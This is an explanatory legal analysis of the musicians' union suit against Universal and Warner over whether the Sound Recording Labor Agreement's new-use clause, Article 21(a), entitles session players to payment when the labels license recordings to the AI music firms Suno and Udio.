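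In the same brief, the union called the labels' position "especially untenable given what they told the courts in June 2024", when they warned that AI music would harm human artists. The contrast is good publicity but a weak legal argument. A court can sometimes stop a party from contradicting what it said in an earlier case, but in the Second Circuit this generally requires that the earlier court accepted the first position. Universal and Warner settled before any judge ruled on whether AI music harms artists. They can also believe that unlicensed AI music hurts musicians and still deny that this contract requires them to share the licence fees.

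Judge Ramos was reviewing the motions in mid-September, according to Houghton. Nobody had reported a decision by early December, nearly three months after the last briefs were due, but a wait that long is not unusual. Federal judges must publicly report how many of their motions have been pending for more than six months. The next count is at the end of March 2027, which gives him some reason to rule by then.

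Although the union has pleaded a single claim, the judge could dismiss the part about payment and let the part about information continue, or give the union another chance to amend. If he dismisses everything, the union can appeal to the Second Circuit. If he lets the case go ahead, the labels generally can't appeal until it ends, and the union can ask him to reopen discovery.

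## What does the musicians' contract say about new uses of recordings?

Both motions to dismiss depend on Article 21(a) of the SRLA, which sets out what a label owes when it uses a recording for a purpose the contract doesn't cover. It also requires the label to notify the union first. As a general rule, the label must pay the musicians whatever another AFM contract would require for that purpose. Six further paragraphs, none of which mentions AI, replace this rule with set rates for particular uses, such as video games and wedding videos.

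### Which text applies

The American Federation of Musicians' *Sound Recording Labor Agreement* (2020) contains the full text of the contract for February 2017 to January 2020. The union and the labels amended it in a March 2023 memorandum. The American Federation of Musicians' *Sound Recording Labor Agreement* (2024) adds the 2023 language to the older text, but only for "illustrative" purposes. The contract in force is therefore the 2017 text as amended by the 2023 memorandum. In its July letter, Warner Music Group dated the current agreement to March 2023 but linked to the 2017 text.

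The American Federation of Musicians quoted the payment rule in Article 21(a) in its amended complaint in July 2026, and the wording was the same as in 2017. Some of the special rates have changed, and the union's 2026 guide for employers gives the current figures.

Universal and Warner announced their deals with Suno and Udio in October and November 2025, before the 2023 contract's original end date of January 31, 2026, so the contract's later expiry shouldn't affect whether it applied to those licences when the labels granted them.

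### The wording of Article 21(a)

The AFM has separate contracts for records, films, television, commercials and other kinds of work, each with its own wages. Under the SRLA, a label may call a recording session only to make a record, a concert DVD or a music video. Article 21(a) covers new uses of those recordings, so that an advertiser can't avoid paying musicians the rates for a commercial by licensing an existing record.

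The clause applies if the label "uses" a record. The contract treats licensing as a form of use, so the clause can apply to Universal and Warner even though Suno and Udio train the models and the labels only give permission. The special rates are all exceptions to Article 21(a) for licences, and they would be unnecessary if the general rule didn't cover licensing. In side letters from 2011 and 2017, the union also gave up certain past claims to new-use payments for "licensing of master recordings". The labels would have needed those waivers only if they thought somebody might bring such claims. Warner didn't dispute in its letter that licensing counts as use.

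It is less clear which parts of an AI company's work count as using a record. The SRLA's definition of "phonograph record" includes a digital audio file, so a developer that copies a file into a training set is fairly clearly using one. But a finished model can run without the original files, so a label could argue that the use ended with the training. A court that agreed could still find a breach, though the musicians might then have a weaker claim to continuing payments.

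The use must also be "for a purpose not covered by this Agreement". Both sides agree that AI meets this condition. The union says so in its complaint, and Warner makes the same point in a heading, under which it quotes the union's statement as an admission. The admission alone doesn't defeat the union's claim, because Article 21(a) applies only to purposes that the SRLA doesn't cover. To defeat the claim, Warner also needs to be right about how the clause sets the price.

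Unlike Article 21(a), other parts of the contract expressly mention future technology. The definition of a record extends to devices that "may come into existence", and Article 26 allows the label to exploit recordings in media "hereafter invented". The labels might argue that Article 21(a) therefore excludes uses that were unknown when it was written. That argument is weak, because the phrase "a purpose not covered" has no time limit, and a rule for unlisted purposes would do little if it covered only known ones. Article 26 does help explain why a label has to pay the players for a new use but doesn't need their permission.

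The label has to pay everyone who worked on the recording "an amount equal to all payments" that the other AFM contract would require. This includes pension contributions but not health contributions. The amount depends on the wages in the other contract, so a label that negotiates a higher licence fee doesn't automatically owe the musicians more.

The other contract is "the AFM agreement that would then be effective" if the musicians had originally made the recording for the new purpose. The label calculates the payment as if it had hired the same people for the new job. "Then" refers to the time of the new use, so a label that licenses a 1975 record for a commercial in 2026 pays 2026 rates. The calculation is straightforward if the union has a contract for the new purpose, but the parties disagree about what happens if it doesn't.

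### A song in a feature film

Films illustrate the general rule. Suppose a studio pays a label $40,000 to use a 1975 soul record in a film. That is above the $7,500 limit for the special low-fee rate, so the musicians' payment depends on the AFM's film contract. The text of that contract from AMPTP, which bargains for the Hollywood studios, has an article on music previously recorded under another AFM agreement. The American Federation of Musicians' *New Use Agreements* explains that musicians on a song licensed for more than the low-fee limit receive a specific wage negotiated in the union's film agreements.

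Film wages rose by 4% on May 4, 2025, according to *Theatrical Motion Pictures & Television Film Forms & Scales* from AFM Local 47, the union's Los Angeles branch. The studio's use of the same record would therefore have cost more in June 2025 than in April. The pension contribution is also set by the film contract, at 11.99% of wages, compared with 14.09% for a record session. The film contract's health contribution of $48.54 a day does not apply, because Article 21(a) excludes such payments.

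Suppose, as a made-up example, that the film wage was $400 per musician. Ten musicians would receive $4,000, and the pension contribution would add $479.60, for a total of $4,479.60. The total would be the same if the studio had paid the label $400,000. The label owes this money unless the studio has signed the AFM's film contract or signs an "assumption agreement", by which a licensee takes over the label's obligations to the musicians.

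The SRLA also covers the reverse case. If a label puts film music on a record and the film contract requires payment for that, Article 16 of the SRLA sets the payment at the SRLA's minimum session fee. The AFM's contracts thus depend on each other for prices. The AFM's *SRLA Licensing Provisions* describes the payment for a new use as generally the wages due "under the agreement that covers the new medium". Warner quoted that description in its letter because it fits the argument that such an agreement must exist.

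Paying everybody a full wage is workable for a large licence, but the wages can exceed the fee for a small one. At the invented wage of $400, a record with 20 musicians would cost $8,959.20 in wages and pension. A label that licensed it to a television programme for $7,500 and had to pay the musicians itself would lose money, so it might refuse the licence or ignore the rule. The special rates address this problem for several kinds of licence.

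### The special rates

The table gives the main rates in their current form. The division of the money among the funds comes from the 2017 text.

| Use of the recording | What the musicians' side receives | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Video game, flat fee under $30,000 | 3% of the fee | Pension fund (2%) and Music Performance Trust Fund (1%) |
| Video game, flat fee of $30,000 or more | $198 for each session musician, plus extras and pension | The musicians |
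| Non-traditional uses, such as online slide shows and musical toys | 3% of the label's revenue from the licence | Special Payments Fund (two-thirds) and Music Performance Trust Fund (one-third) |
| Television or film in the US or Canada, fee of $7,500 or less | 7% of the fee or $165, whichever is more, plus pension | The same two funds, with the pension money going to the pension fund |
| Mobile app | 3% of the label's revenue | The same two funds |
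| Wedding videos, business presentations and the like, fee of $2,500 or less | 3% of the label's revenue | The same two funds |
| Television, film or commercials made and used only abroad | 4% of the fee, with a minimum of $150 and a maximum of $4,500 | The same two funds |

#### Video games

If a label licenses a song to a game for a flat fee of $20,000, the musicians' side receives 3%, or $600. The pension fund gets $400 and the Music Performance Trust Fund gets $200. None of the money goes directly to the people who played on the song, and the $400 doesn't count towards any particular musician's pension.

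If the fee is $50,000, each session musician gets $198 instead. Five players receive $990, and a pension contribution at the 2017 text's rate of 14.17% adds $140.28, so the label pays about $1,130. The label pays more if one of them was the leader, played several instruments or recorded more than one part. The SRLA's general pension rate has since fallen to 14.09%, which would lower the total by less than a dollar.

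The label in this example pays 3% of the smaller fee and about 2.3% of the larger one. Above the $30,000 limit, the payment depends on how many musicians played, so with a 40-piece orchestra on the track, the $50,000 licence would cost the label about $9,042, or 18% of the fee. The label owes nothing more if it later extends or renews the licence.

When a game licence pays the label according to sales, the label adds up what it receives over the first five quarters of sales reports. If the total reaches $30,000, each musician gets $198. If it doesn't, the label makes a single payment of 3.25% of the total to the pension fund and the Music Performance Trust Fund, which would be $650 on $20,000 of income.

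The 2017 text limits the $198 payment to "non-royalty musicians" when the licence fee is flat, but refers only to "musicians" when the fee depends on sales. The union's guide limits the payment to non-royalty musicians in both cases, which is probably what the parties meant.

#### Television and film

For a $5,000 television licence, the 7% payment is $350, of which $233.33 goes to the Special Payments Fund and $116.67 to the Music Performance Trust Fund. A pension payment at the current SRLA rate would add about $49 if the parties calculate it on the $350. The $165 minimum applies to any licence below about $2,357, so the musicians' side gets 16.5% of a $1,000 licence.

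The television company is supposed to pay the musicians' money on top of the licence fee. The label has to make this payment a condition of the licence and normally sends one invoice for both. If the television company pays only the licence fee, the label has to cover the musicians' money only if it tried less hard to collect it than to collect its own fee.

Above $7,500, the general rule applies again and each musician gets a full wage, so a slightly higher licence fee can lead to a much larger payment. On a $7,500 licence, the two funds receive $525, plus pension, however many people played on the record. On a $7,501 licence, the ten musicians in the film example would cost $4,479.60. US commercials have no low-fee rate.

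#### Online, mobile and private uses

The 3% rate for non-traditional uses covers three kinds of licence. The first is for digital chips in consumer products, such as a toy that plays a song. The second is for consumers adding music to their own online pictures and videos, and the 2017 text gives JibJab and Flickr as examples. The third is for programmes made for new media, such as web series and video podcasts, but not those comparable to full-length scripted television, such as *House of Cards*. Since 2023, blanket licences for services like TikTok have followed a different formula, based on the percentages for streaming.

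On a $10,000 licence, the 3% payment is $300, with $200 going to the Special Payments Fund and $100 to the Music Performance Trust Fund. The same amounts apply to a mobile app licence, but only if the label receives revenue from it. The mobile rate covers apps on iOS, Android and any similar system that the union approves, except music players and other apps used mainly to play records.

Under the 2017 text, the mobile rate was set to expire on January 31, 2020, except for licences that labels had already granted. The union's 2026 guide still lists the rate, so the parties evidently renewed it.

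The private rate covers weddings, bar and bat mitzvahs, quinceañeras, yearbooks and similar videos, as well as business conferences. The licence must cost $2,500 or less and must not allow anyone to make the result public. 3% of the maximum fee is $75, and a label would have trouble finding and paying a dozen musicians out of that.

#### Foreign licences

Under the 2017 text, labels paid 4% for commercials, with a minimum of $150, and 3% for television and films, with a minimum of $100, when a producer made and used the work entirely outside the United States and Canada. Neither payment could exceed $3,500.

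The American Federation of Musicians' current guide gives a single rate of 4%, with a minimum of $150 and a maximum of $4,500. The 2023 memorandum therefore appears to have raised the rate for television and films to match the rate for commercials, and to have raised the maximum for all three. A $50,000 fee for using a song in a French film would have produced a payment of $1,500 under the old terms and now produces $2,000. On a $200,000 fee for a foreign commercial, 4% would be $8,000, but the maximum limits the payment to $4,500, up from $3,500.

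If a foreign advertiser makes a commercial abroad and then runs it in the United States, the musicians are owed the full new-use payment at the higher US rates. That payment isn't owed merely because Americans come across the commercial on the advertiser's website. Foreign versions of the non-traditional and mobile uses still carry the 3% rate, with a maximum of $3,500.

### Who gets paid, and for what

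Under the general rule and the larger game licences, payments go to the people who worked on a particular recording, while the other special rates go to funds. Article 21(h), which sets out how the special rates operate, puts the Special Payments Fund's share into its general pool so that the fund doesn't have to identify the individual musicians. A cellist on a record that a label licenses to a mobile app may benefit from that pool, but she gets no payment tied to her own track.

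The AFM simplifies this structure in its pleading. It says that paragraphs (b) to (h) set the label's obligation as a percentage of its licensing revenue "in certain circumstances", and gives video games as an example. That is correct for small game licences, but larger ones require a fixed sum per musician, and paragraph (h) sets no rate of its own.

For AI, the choice between paying each musician and paying a percentage could matter more than the exact rate. Suppose a label licensed 10,000 recordings with five session musicians on each. At the game rate of $198 plus pension, it would owe about $11.3 million, whatever the AI company paid for the licence. At 3%, it would owe $3 million on a $100 million licence, and the licence fee would have to reach about $377 million for the two methods to produce the same payment. These recording numbers and licence fees are hypothetical, and neither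 rate applies to AI by its own terms. Still, a label might prefer a percentage for a very large catalogue, while the union might prefer individual payments.

Each special rate covers a fairly narrow kind of use, limited by product, fee size or country. A licence outside those limits, such as a $7,501 television licence or one for a song in *House of Cards*, falls under the general rule. Warner's lawyer told Judge Ramos in July that the parties added the video game and foreign rates after disagreements over whether any existing AFM contract applied, Music Business Worldwide reported.

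At the July hearing, the AFM's lawyer conceded that the SRLA contains no rate for AI use and that no other AFM agreement covers it, according to Music Business Worldwide. The union therefore relies mainly on the general rule in Article 21(a), which doesn't include a figure.

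## Is payment owed if no union agreement sets a price for AI?

Both sides agree that no AFM contract covers AI. The union argues that the labels promised to pay for every new use, and that this promise binds them even when nobody has set a price. The labels say that without a price they owe nothing.

### The labels' argument

The argument has three steps:

1. Article 21(a) contains no price of its own and borrows one from the AFM agreement for the new purpose.
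2. No AFM agreement covers AI.
3. The labels therefore owe the musicians nothing for an AI licence.

The union mainly disputes the conclusion. At the July 21 conference, its lawyer, Eyad Asad, conceded that no rate exists and said there was "no underlying agreement for AI use", according to the transcript that Music Business Worldwide reviewed. The union also argues that some existing rates might cover part of what the AI companies do, but its main argument doesn't depend on those rates.

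Universal, which has made the labels' case most clearly, called Article 21(a) "a rate-conversion provision, not an open-ended royalty provision" in its July 7 letter, Music Business Worldwide reported. On this reading, the clause treats a record session as a film or commercial session and requires payment of the matching wage. If there is no matching wage, the clause has no effect. Universal's August 5 brief argued that if the agreement meant to measure a payment doesn't exist, the result "is no payment at all".

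The labels can also point to the end of the payment rule, which has the label pay what another AFM agreement would require if the musicians had made the recording "for the purpose set forth under that agreement". This seems to depend on an AFM agreement that already sets out the new purpose, and none sets out AI training.

But Warner Music Group overstated its case when it wrote that Article 21 "does not itself confer legal rights". A label that licenses a song to a film studio has usually not signed the AFM's film contract, so that contract can't oblige the label to pay. Article 21(a) creates the obligation, and the film contract sets only the amount. Warner's argument holds without that claim, but the union's case starts from the same distinction between an obligation and its amount.

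### The union's argument

Under Article 21(a), a company that uses a record for a purpose the SRLA doesn't cover "shall pay" the musicians who worked on it. The AFM reads those words as a promise to pay and the rest of the sentence as a way to calculate the amount. According to Complete Music Update, the union wrote in its July letters to the court that the clause "applies to all new uses", including those for which no AFM agreement sets a rate.

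The AFM also argues from the clause's purpose. It told the court that a bargain in 1999 "opened the door to reusing recordings for purposes not known at the time", and that the labels agreed to compensate musicians in return. If the labels can reuse recordings in unforeseen ways without paying, musicians lose what they gained from that bargain. The union also says its contracts have had new-use clauses "in one form or another" since the 1940s. Both claims can be true if the 1999 contract loosened an older restriction, but the union will need documents or witnesses to show what the parties agreed in 1999.

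Some of the best evidence for the union is in the special rates that follow Article 21(a). In the text published by the American Federation of Musicians, the rule for video games sets "the payment required by paragraph 21" at "3% of the license fee". This wording implies that Article 21 already requires the payment and that the 3% is only its amount. The labels could reply that the video game rule is itself part of Article 21, so the phrase may mean only the payment that this rule creates.

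The rule for mobile apps raises a similar question, because it requires a label to pay "a new use fee" only if the app licence brings it revenue. The parties would have had little reason to add that limit if labels owed nothing for apps in the first place. This point depends on whether the AFM had another contract covering music for apps when the parties wrote the rule. If so, the general rule already applied to apps, and the limit reduced what labels would otherwise have owed. Without such a contract, the limit is hard to explain on the labels' reading, except as a cautious way to settle an argument.

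The union's fallback is that Article 21(a) is at least ambiguous, which would be enough to keep the case alive for now.

In its September brief, the AFM said it was not asking the court to "supply terms the parties did not agree to", Music Business Worldwide reported. That is hard to reconcile with the union's concession about the rate. The union wants damages, and unless an existing rate applies, the court would have to work out a figure that the parties never agreed on.

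The union is also asking for AI payments in the next contract. According to Labor Heritage Foundation's *‘Human Made, Human Paid’* (2026), the union launched a campaign on October 20 for consent, credit and payment, covering both AI use and the labels' licensing deals. Warner had already cited the union's earlier bargaining demands as a sign that the current contract provides no such payment. That inference is weak, because a union that believes it is owed an unspecified sum still has reason to bargain for a specific one.

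### What the judge asked on July 21

Judge Ramos questioned both sides at the conference. He said the labels were presumably benefiting from licensing the music to AI companies, and asked why they shouldn't pay the music's authors.

The law is less favorable to the union than the question's wording suggests. Under Article 26 of the SRLA, the musicians' work is "made for hire", which makes the label the legal author of the recording.

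The judge also compared the dispute to rap sampling. He said that unions, artists and labels had eventually settled that new use through negotiation, and he asked why AI was different. The comparison favours the labels because it suggests that bargaining should come before payment.

He then said he understood Universal to be arguing that the agreement required it to "sit down with AFM or the artists and determine to what extent" the musicians would benefit, not that they "are not entitled to anything". Orin Snyder, Universal's lead lawyer, replied that this was "precisely correct".

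Snyder's answer made Universal sound reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with the brief his team filed two weeks later. Article 21(a) doesn't mention negotiation. If the clause covers only new uses that already have a price, it requires nothing for AI, not even talks. If the SRLA does require Universal to work out the musicians' share, then it gives them something for a new use that has no price. Universal can avoid this conflict by saying that its duty to negotiate comes from general labour law, which requires employers to bargain with a recognised union. The musicians would then be "entitled" to a discussion that could end with no payment.

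A promise to negotiate may also be hard to enforce. Warner's letter cites *Candid Productions v. International Skating Union* (1982), in which a judge in the same New York court found a promise to negotiate television rights in good faith too vague to enforce. The AFM therefore needs Article 21(a) to impose a duty to pay, because a duty to negotiate would help it little.

Lawyers' remarks at a conference don't usually bind their clients on what a contract means, so neither Snyder's "Exactly" nor Asad's view that the duty to pay survives without a rate is likely to decide anything. Asad's concession that no rate exists is different because it concerns a fact, and the union has since based its argument on it.

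### Is licensing a recording the same as using it?

Suno and Udio did the training with permission from Universal and Warner, so a label might argue that it has not itself "used" anything. The special rates for licences weaken that defence, and Article 24, on transfers of rights, weakens it further.

A licensee that signs the standard "assumption agreement" in Article 24 takes on "all of the Company's obligations" for the recording, including paying the musicians if the licensee puts it to a new use. A licensee can only take over obligations that the label had, so under the contract the label must otherwise have to pay for a licensee's new use.

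If the licensee doesn't sign, the label "shall continue to be liable", with an exception for a licensee that has signed the AFM agreement for the intended use. Suno and Udio can't qualify for that exception because there is no AFM agreement for AI.

The AI companies most likely haven't signed assumption agreements. Warner didn't mention any in its letter, though one would have given its labels a separate defence. If the companies did sign them, the union should be pursuing those companies, and the standard form lets it ask a court to block use of the recording until the licensee pays.

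Article 24 also gives the labels some support. It repeats the formula from Article 21(a), and its exception refers to "the Federation agreement applicable to the use". Its drafters seem to have assumed that every use would have its own AFM agreement, and may not have considered a use without one.

Article 19 offers the labels a stranger argument. It says that, with a few listed exceptions, nothing in the SRLA relates to "dubbing", meaning copying recorded music, to produce devices other than records, concert DVDs and music videos. Article 21 is not among the exceptions. A label could say that copying songs to build an AI model is dubbing of this kind and so falls outside the contract. But a literal reading of Article 19 would also cancel the payments for films and video games, which the parties plainly intended. Courts generally prefer a specific rule to a general one that would cancel it.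 Press reports don't mention either label making this argument.

### Is there an AFM contract for making training data?

Article 21(a) treats the musicians as if they had been hired for the new purpose from the start. For an AI licence, the comparison would be a session held to make training data, where a company hires a string section, for example, and trains a model on the recording without releasing it.

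The SRLA can't set a price for that session. The American Federation of Musicians' *SRLA Signatory Packet rates through 7.31.2026* (2026) bars employers from using the contract for tracks "not intended for consumer sale or streaming distribution." The union directs some projects with limited distribution to its agreements for small releases, but a training recording may have no audience. Asad's concession that there is no agreement "for AI use" seems broad enough to settle the matter in this case.

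The union could still defend the comparison by pointing to the clause's conditional wording. The label owes what "would be required" under the agreement that "would then be effective", and a real training session would presumably have needed some agreement between the employer and the union. The court could then ask what terms that agreement would have contained. This reading is clever but probably not the natural one. The clause is conditional because the session is hypothetical, and nothing suggests that the agreement should be hypothetical too. Press accounts of the union's brief don't mention this argument.

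The labels' reading could also, oddly, leave them owing money at a rate they had never discussed. The AFM negotiates its film contract with the Hollywood studios, so record labels already pay prices that other employers agreed to. Suppose the AFM signed a contract with an AI company that wanted to hire musicians to record training data. That would be an AFM agreement for AI training, so under the labels' theory its wages would set the price for any later licence that allowed such training.

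The labels would probably object if the union signed a token deal just to create a high price, and a new contract would not apply to licences granted in 2025. Still, their reading is less harsh because the union could sign an agreement that sets a price. That possibility also weakens Universal's suggestion that the musicians' share is for the labels and the union to settle between themselves.

### What follows from each reading

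If a label licenses a 1975 soul record to a US television programme for $7,501, everyone who played on it gets a full session payment. Under the labels' reading, those musicians get nothing when the label includes the record in a catalogue licence that brings in millions from an AI company. The AFM calls this result "nonsensical" because technology changes quickly and a clause about uncovered purposes should matter most for purposes nobody foresaw.

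The result is unattractive, but two parties could rationally agree to pay known prices for known uses and leave the rest for the next negotiation, particularly if they negotiate every few years. A label also wants to know what it will owe before it signs a licence. Under Article 21(a), it can look up the film wage before agreeing to a film licence. Under the union's reading, it would sign an AI licence without knowing whether the musicians' share was trivial or larger than the fee.

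Waiting for the next contract also puts musicians' pay at risk. A label can grant a long licence while no rate exists, and unless the next SRLA applies retroactively, the musicians may never be paid for it. The label decides when to sign, so it can benefit from doing so before a rate is negotiated.

The union's reading avoids that problem but creates a harder one for the court, because a judge or jury would have to choose both a method for calculating payment and an amount. The SRLA contains percentages, flat sums and full session wages, which produce very different totals when applied to a large catalogue. Neither side would have much certainty if every new technology led to such a trial.

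### How courts read a labour contract

The basic rule, set by the Supreme Court in *M&G Polymers v. Tackett* (2015), is that courts must read labour contracts by ordinary contract principles, at least where those principles don't conflict with federal labour policy. Retired chemical workers argued that their union contract had promised them free health care for life. The appeals court had relied on a presumption that such promises usually last for life. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that presumption, saying it amounted to "placing a thumb on the scale" for the retirees.

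*Tackett* hurts the AFM in one way, because the union can't win by arguing that labour contracts exist to protect workers and that doubts should go in their favour. The Court also would not read a contract's silence about how long benefits last as a promise of lifetime benefits. The labels can argue that silence about AI is likewise not a promise to pay for it.

But in addition to the agreement's silence, the AFM relies on the words "shall pay" and a clause that applies to purposes the agreement doesn't cover. Under ordinary contract principles, a court must also read the clause alongside the rest of the contract, including the wording on video games, mobile apps and assumption agreements.

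In the Second Circuit, a judge can dismiss a contract claim at the start of a case if the contract's unambiguous terms defeat it. A term is ambiguous if a reasonable person who knew the whole agreement and the customs of the trade could read it in more than one way. The parties' disagreement over a term's meaning doesn't by itself make the term ambiguous.

The leading example is *Eternity Global Master Fund v. Morgan Guaranty Trust* (2004). An investment fund bought a form of insurance against a default or restructuring of Argentina's debt. In 2001 Argentina invited its bondholders to exchange their bonds for new ones, and the fund claimed this was a restructuring. The trial judge dismissed the claim, but the Second Circuit revived it because the contract was unclear on this point. The court explained that a claim based on a materially ambiguous term generally can't be dismissed on the pleadings.

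If Judge Ramos finds Article 21(a) ambiguous, the parties can introduce evidence of what they meant by it, such as proposals from the 1999 negotiations or records of how the labels handled earlier uses that had no rate. Lawyers can describe that history in a brief or at a conference, as Warner's lawyer did with the video game rate, but the judge should not weigh competing accounts of it at this stage.

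Article 27 of the contract could support either side. It sets up a joint committee to discuss shared problems, including "payments to musicians for the new use of previously recorded music in multimedia programs". The labels could cite this as proof that terms for new technology are left to bargaining. The union could answer that the committee was to review payments, which suggests that the parties expected the musicians to be paid.

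The labels' reading of the payment rule is the more natural one if the rule is read on its own, mainly because it ends by referring to a purpose "set forth" in another agreement. But the surrounding provisions make the union's reading plausible. The union needs only a reasonable interpretation for now, so it has a fair chance of surviving the motions on this point, unless the missing price defeats the claim anyway.

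### Can a court supply a missing price?

Courts fairly often supply a missing term when the parties clearly meant to make a deal. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of US contract law, says that a court should supply a reasonable term if a sufficiently definite contract leaves out something essential. Federal law governs cases under Section 301, but federal judges borrow from state law and general principles like this one.

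The rules for selling goods don't govern labour contracts, but they address nearly the same problem. In most US states, if a contract sets the price by a standard that an outside body is supposed to publish, and the body never publishes it, the buyer owes a reasonable price. However, there is no contract if the parties intended to be bound only once the price was fixed.

New York's highest court has treated contracts that leave a price open differently depending on whether they provide a way to determine it. In *Joseph Martin, Jr., Delicatessen v. Schumacher* (1981), a shop's lease could be renewed at a rent "to be agreed upon". The court refused to set the rent because the lease gave no method for doing so. In *Cobble Hill Nursing Home v. Henry & Warren* (1989), a nursing home operator had an option to buy its building at a price that the state health department would determine. The court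 enforced the option because the contract pointed to an outside source for the price.

Article 21(a) falls somewhere between those cases. Its method is to find the AFM agreement for the new purpose and apply the wages in it. That works for a film, but no such agreement exists for AI, so the court is close to the position of the judges who were asked to invent a rent. The AFM can say that the parties at least described the kind of price they wanted, namely a payment to each player at union wages, as if for new work. That description gives a court more guidance than "to be agreed upon".

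The AFM might also rely on the rule that a party that clearly breached a contract isn't excused because the amount of damages is uncertain. In *Contemporary Mission v. Famous Music* (1977), a record company had stopped promoting a rock opera, and nobody could know how many copies it would otherwise have sold. The Second Circuit let the creators use sales statistics to estimate their lost royalties. But the contract in that case set the royalty, so only the sales were uncertain, whereas the AFM has no agreed rate for AI.

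A court could also rule on whether the labels had a duty to pay without setting a price. The union has asked for a declaration that the labels broke the SRLA by failing to pay. Judge Ramos could in principle decide that question and leave the parties to negotiate the amount, with a later trial on damages if they could not agree. The court would not have to invent a rate at first, but if it could never identify an amount, it would be hard to explain what the labels had failed to pay.

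*Tackett*'s reservation about federal labour policy may also make a judge more reluctant to set wages between a union and an employer than to set a reasonable price for a delivery of steel.

### The settlement money

The claim to the settlement money is weaker than the claim to payment for the new licences. The American Federation of Musicians (AFM) alleges that the AI companies paid the labels for past infringement as well as for licences, and that the labels have not shared the "settlement proceeds" with the musicians. Warner Music Group answers in a footnote that no AFM agreement gives musicians a share of such money.

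Article 21(a) applies when the company uses a record. Suno and Udio had no permission when they first copied the recordings, which is why the labels sued them, so it would be odd to call that copying a use by the labels. Money that compensates a copyright owner for infringement also isn't a licence fee, and both sides agree that the musicians don't own the copyrights.

The union has a better argument if the settlements approved the earlier training after the fact, as it alleges on information and belief. A settlement normally includes a promise not to sue over past conduct, and US courts often describe a non-exclusive licence as a promise not to sue over what the licensee does. The AFM could argue that a label paid to excuse past training has, in substance, licensed it. The labels could reply that ending a lawsuit over a wrong is different from permitting the conduct. Much would depend on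 the wording of the settlements, which the union hasn't seen.

Even if the union wins on that point, the musicians wouldn't necessarily get a share of the proceeds, because under the general rule the payment doesn't rise with the amount the label receives. The union's formal demands fit this rule better than the introduction to its complaint does. The union asks the court to declare that the labels failed to pay for the use of recordings in the AI platforms, but doesn't ask for a declaration about the settlement money.

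If a court adopted a percentage, the division between settlement and licence would affect how much the musicians' side received. Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI company paid a label $100 million, and the contracts assigned $60 million to past copying and $40 million to future use. At 3%, the musicians' side would receive $3 million on the whole sum but only $1.2 million on the licence. The label and the AI company chose the division, and the label would have a reason to assign more to past copying. The union would therefore want to see the settlements even if it had no right to the settlement money itself.

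### The labels' own words

The AFM accuses the labels of inconsistency. They warned in 2024 that AI music would harm human artists, then licensed recordings to the same AI companies and, the union says, did not pay the musicians.

The labels' statements are weak evidence of what Article 21(a) means. The labels made them in June 2024, more than a year after signing the current SRLA, and the statements were about copyright and competition. A party's conduct under a contract can sometimes show how it understood the terms, but the labels weren't performing or interpreting the SRLA when they sued Suno and Udio.

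The statements have some value on narrower points. The labels described AI training as copying and "ingesting" their recordings, so it would be awkward for them to argue now that training doesn't use a record. If a court had to set a reasonable price, it might also consider the labels' warning that AI tracks would displace human-made recordings, because session players would then lose work. The labels could answer that licensed services with limits on downloads do less damage than the unlicensed ones they were describing.

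The union also quotes the labels' statements about the settlements. Universal spoke of its "commitment to do what's right by our artists and songwriters", and Warner called its Suno deal "a victory for the creative community that benefits everyone". Universal's phrase doesn't obviously include session musicians, and the company could pay only royalty artists without contradicting it. Warner's "everyone" is harder to reconcile with paying the players nothing, but few judges would treat a slogan in a press release as a contractual promise.

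## Could a rate already in the contract cover AI licences?

The union's lawyer conceded in July that no AFM contract sets a rate for AI, but several provisions of the SRLA set prices for things that resemble parts of what Suno and Udio do. If one of them applies, the labels can't say that the contract has no price for that part, and the court wouldn't have to invent one. In court, the AFM has raised the sampling fees and the existing rates for streaming and film as possible matches. The other candidates below are interpretations of the contract text that neither side appears to have argued.

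### Sampling

A producer who samples a record copies a piece of it, such as a drum break, into a new song. The SRLA sets the fees for sampling in an exhibit on wages, outside Article 21. According to Music Business Worldwide, the AFM argued in its September brief that these fees could be used to price some of what the AI companies do, because they apply when somebody copies a piece of a record into a computer and reuses it in a different song. The union wrote that the fees are "an existing contractual payment reference" even on the labels' reading of the contract.

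The label pays $400 for the first sample from a record and $250 for each further one. If its revenue from the use exceeds $25,000, it tops up the payment to 2% of that revenue. A $20,000 licence for one sample costs the label $400, and a $50,000 licence costs $1,000. The Special Payments Fund deducts its costs and divides the rest equally among the players it can identify on the sampled track. Royalty artists and symphonic musicians don't get a share. On the $50,000 licence, five session musicians would receive up to $200 each.

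The contract text published by the American Federation of Musicians defines a sample as "a portion" of a record that somebody encodes into a sampler, computer or similar device to play back later in another song. The result must also appear on a commercially released record, concert DVD or music video.

Training involves encoding recordings in a computer but meets little else in that definition. The definition excludes material identical to all or substantially all of a recording, which rules out a developer's copies of whole tracks. The developer also makes those copies to adjust the model's numbers, not to play them back.

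Udio's planned Remix mode, which changes the genre of an existing recording, is a better fit. Suppose a user turns a country track into reggae. If the output keeps the original fiddle and adds a new rhythm section, Udio has placed part of one recording in another. If the model generates every sound afresh, the output contains none of the original recording, even if it imitates it closely. It isn't clear which Udio does. A label could also argue that a reggae version is still the same song, and that a track users can't take out of the app isn't a commercial release.

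The price would be odd too. The $400 covers the use of a sample in one new record, however often the producer repeats it there. If that rate applied literally to Remix, a thousand reggae versions of one country track would cost $400,000, possibly far more than the users had paid. A court might treat the whole licence to Udio as a single use, but the parties didn't write these terms for a product that makes new recordings on demand.

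The argument is also hard to reconcile with the amended complaint. There, the American Federation of Musicians treats AI as a purpose outside the SRLA, whereas sampling is covered by it. The federation doesn't mention sampling in the complaint either, and courts generally don't let a plaintiff add a claim for the first time in a brief. A sampling payment also settles everything else the label owes for that sample, including new-use fees, so the musicians couldn't collect both.

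The AFM seems aware that the sampling terms have limits. It told the court that they "at minimum" make dismissal premature, and they are more useful for opposing dismissal than for measuring what the labels owe for training.

### AI tracks on streaming services and in films

The AFM has also argued that AI outputs may be used in ways that already carry rates, such as streaming or film, according to Music Business Worldwide. But those rates apply to recordings on which AFM musicians played, and a generated track may not count as one.

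For streaming, the 2017 text requires labels to pay 0.36% of their worldwide receipts, but no less than 0.5% and no more than 0.55% of their US receipts. The recordings must come from master records "containing music" that musicians performed under the SRLA. A generated track that only imitates a horn section doesn't obviously qualify.

A more ambitious reading would count a trained model as a master record. The contract defines that term to include any "device from which" somebody produces another record, and a model is arguably such a device. But the model would also have to contain the musicians' music, and a label could answer that it contains only numbers. Press reports don't mention the union arguing that a model is a master record.

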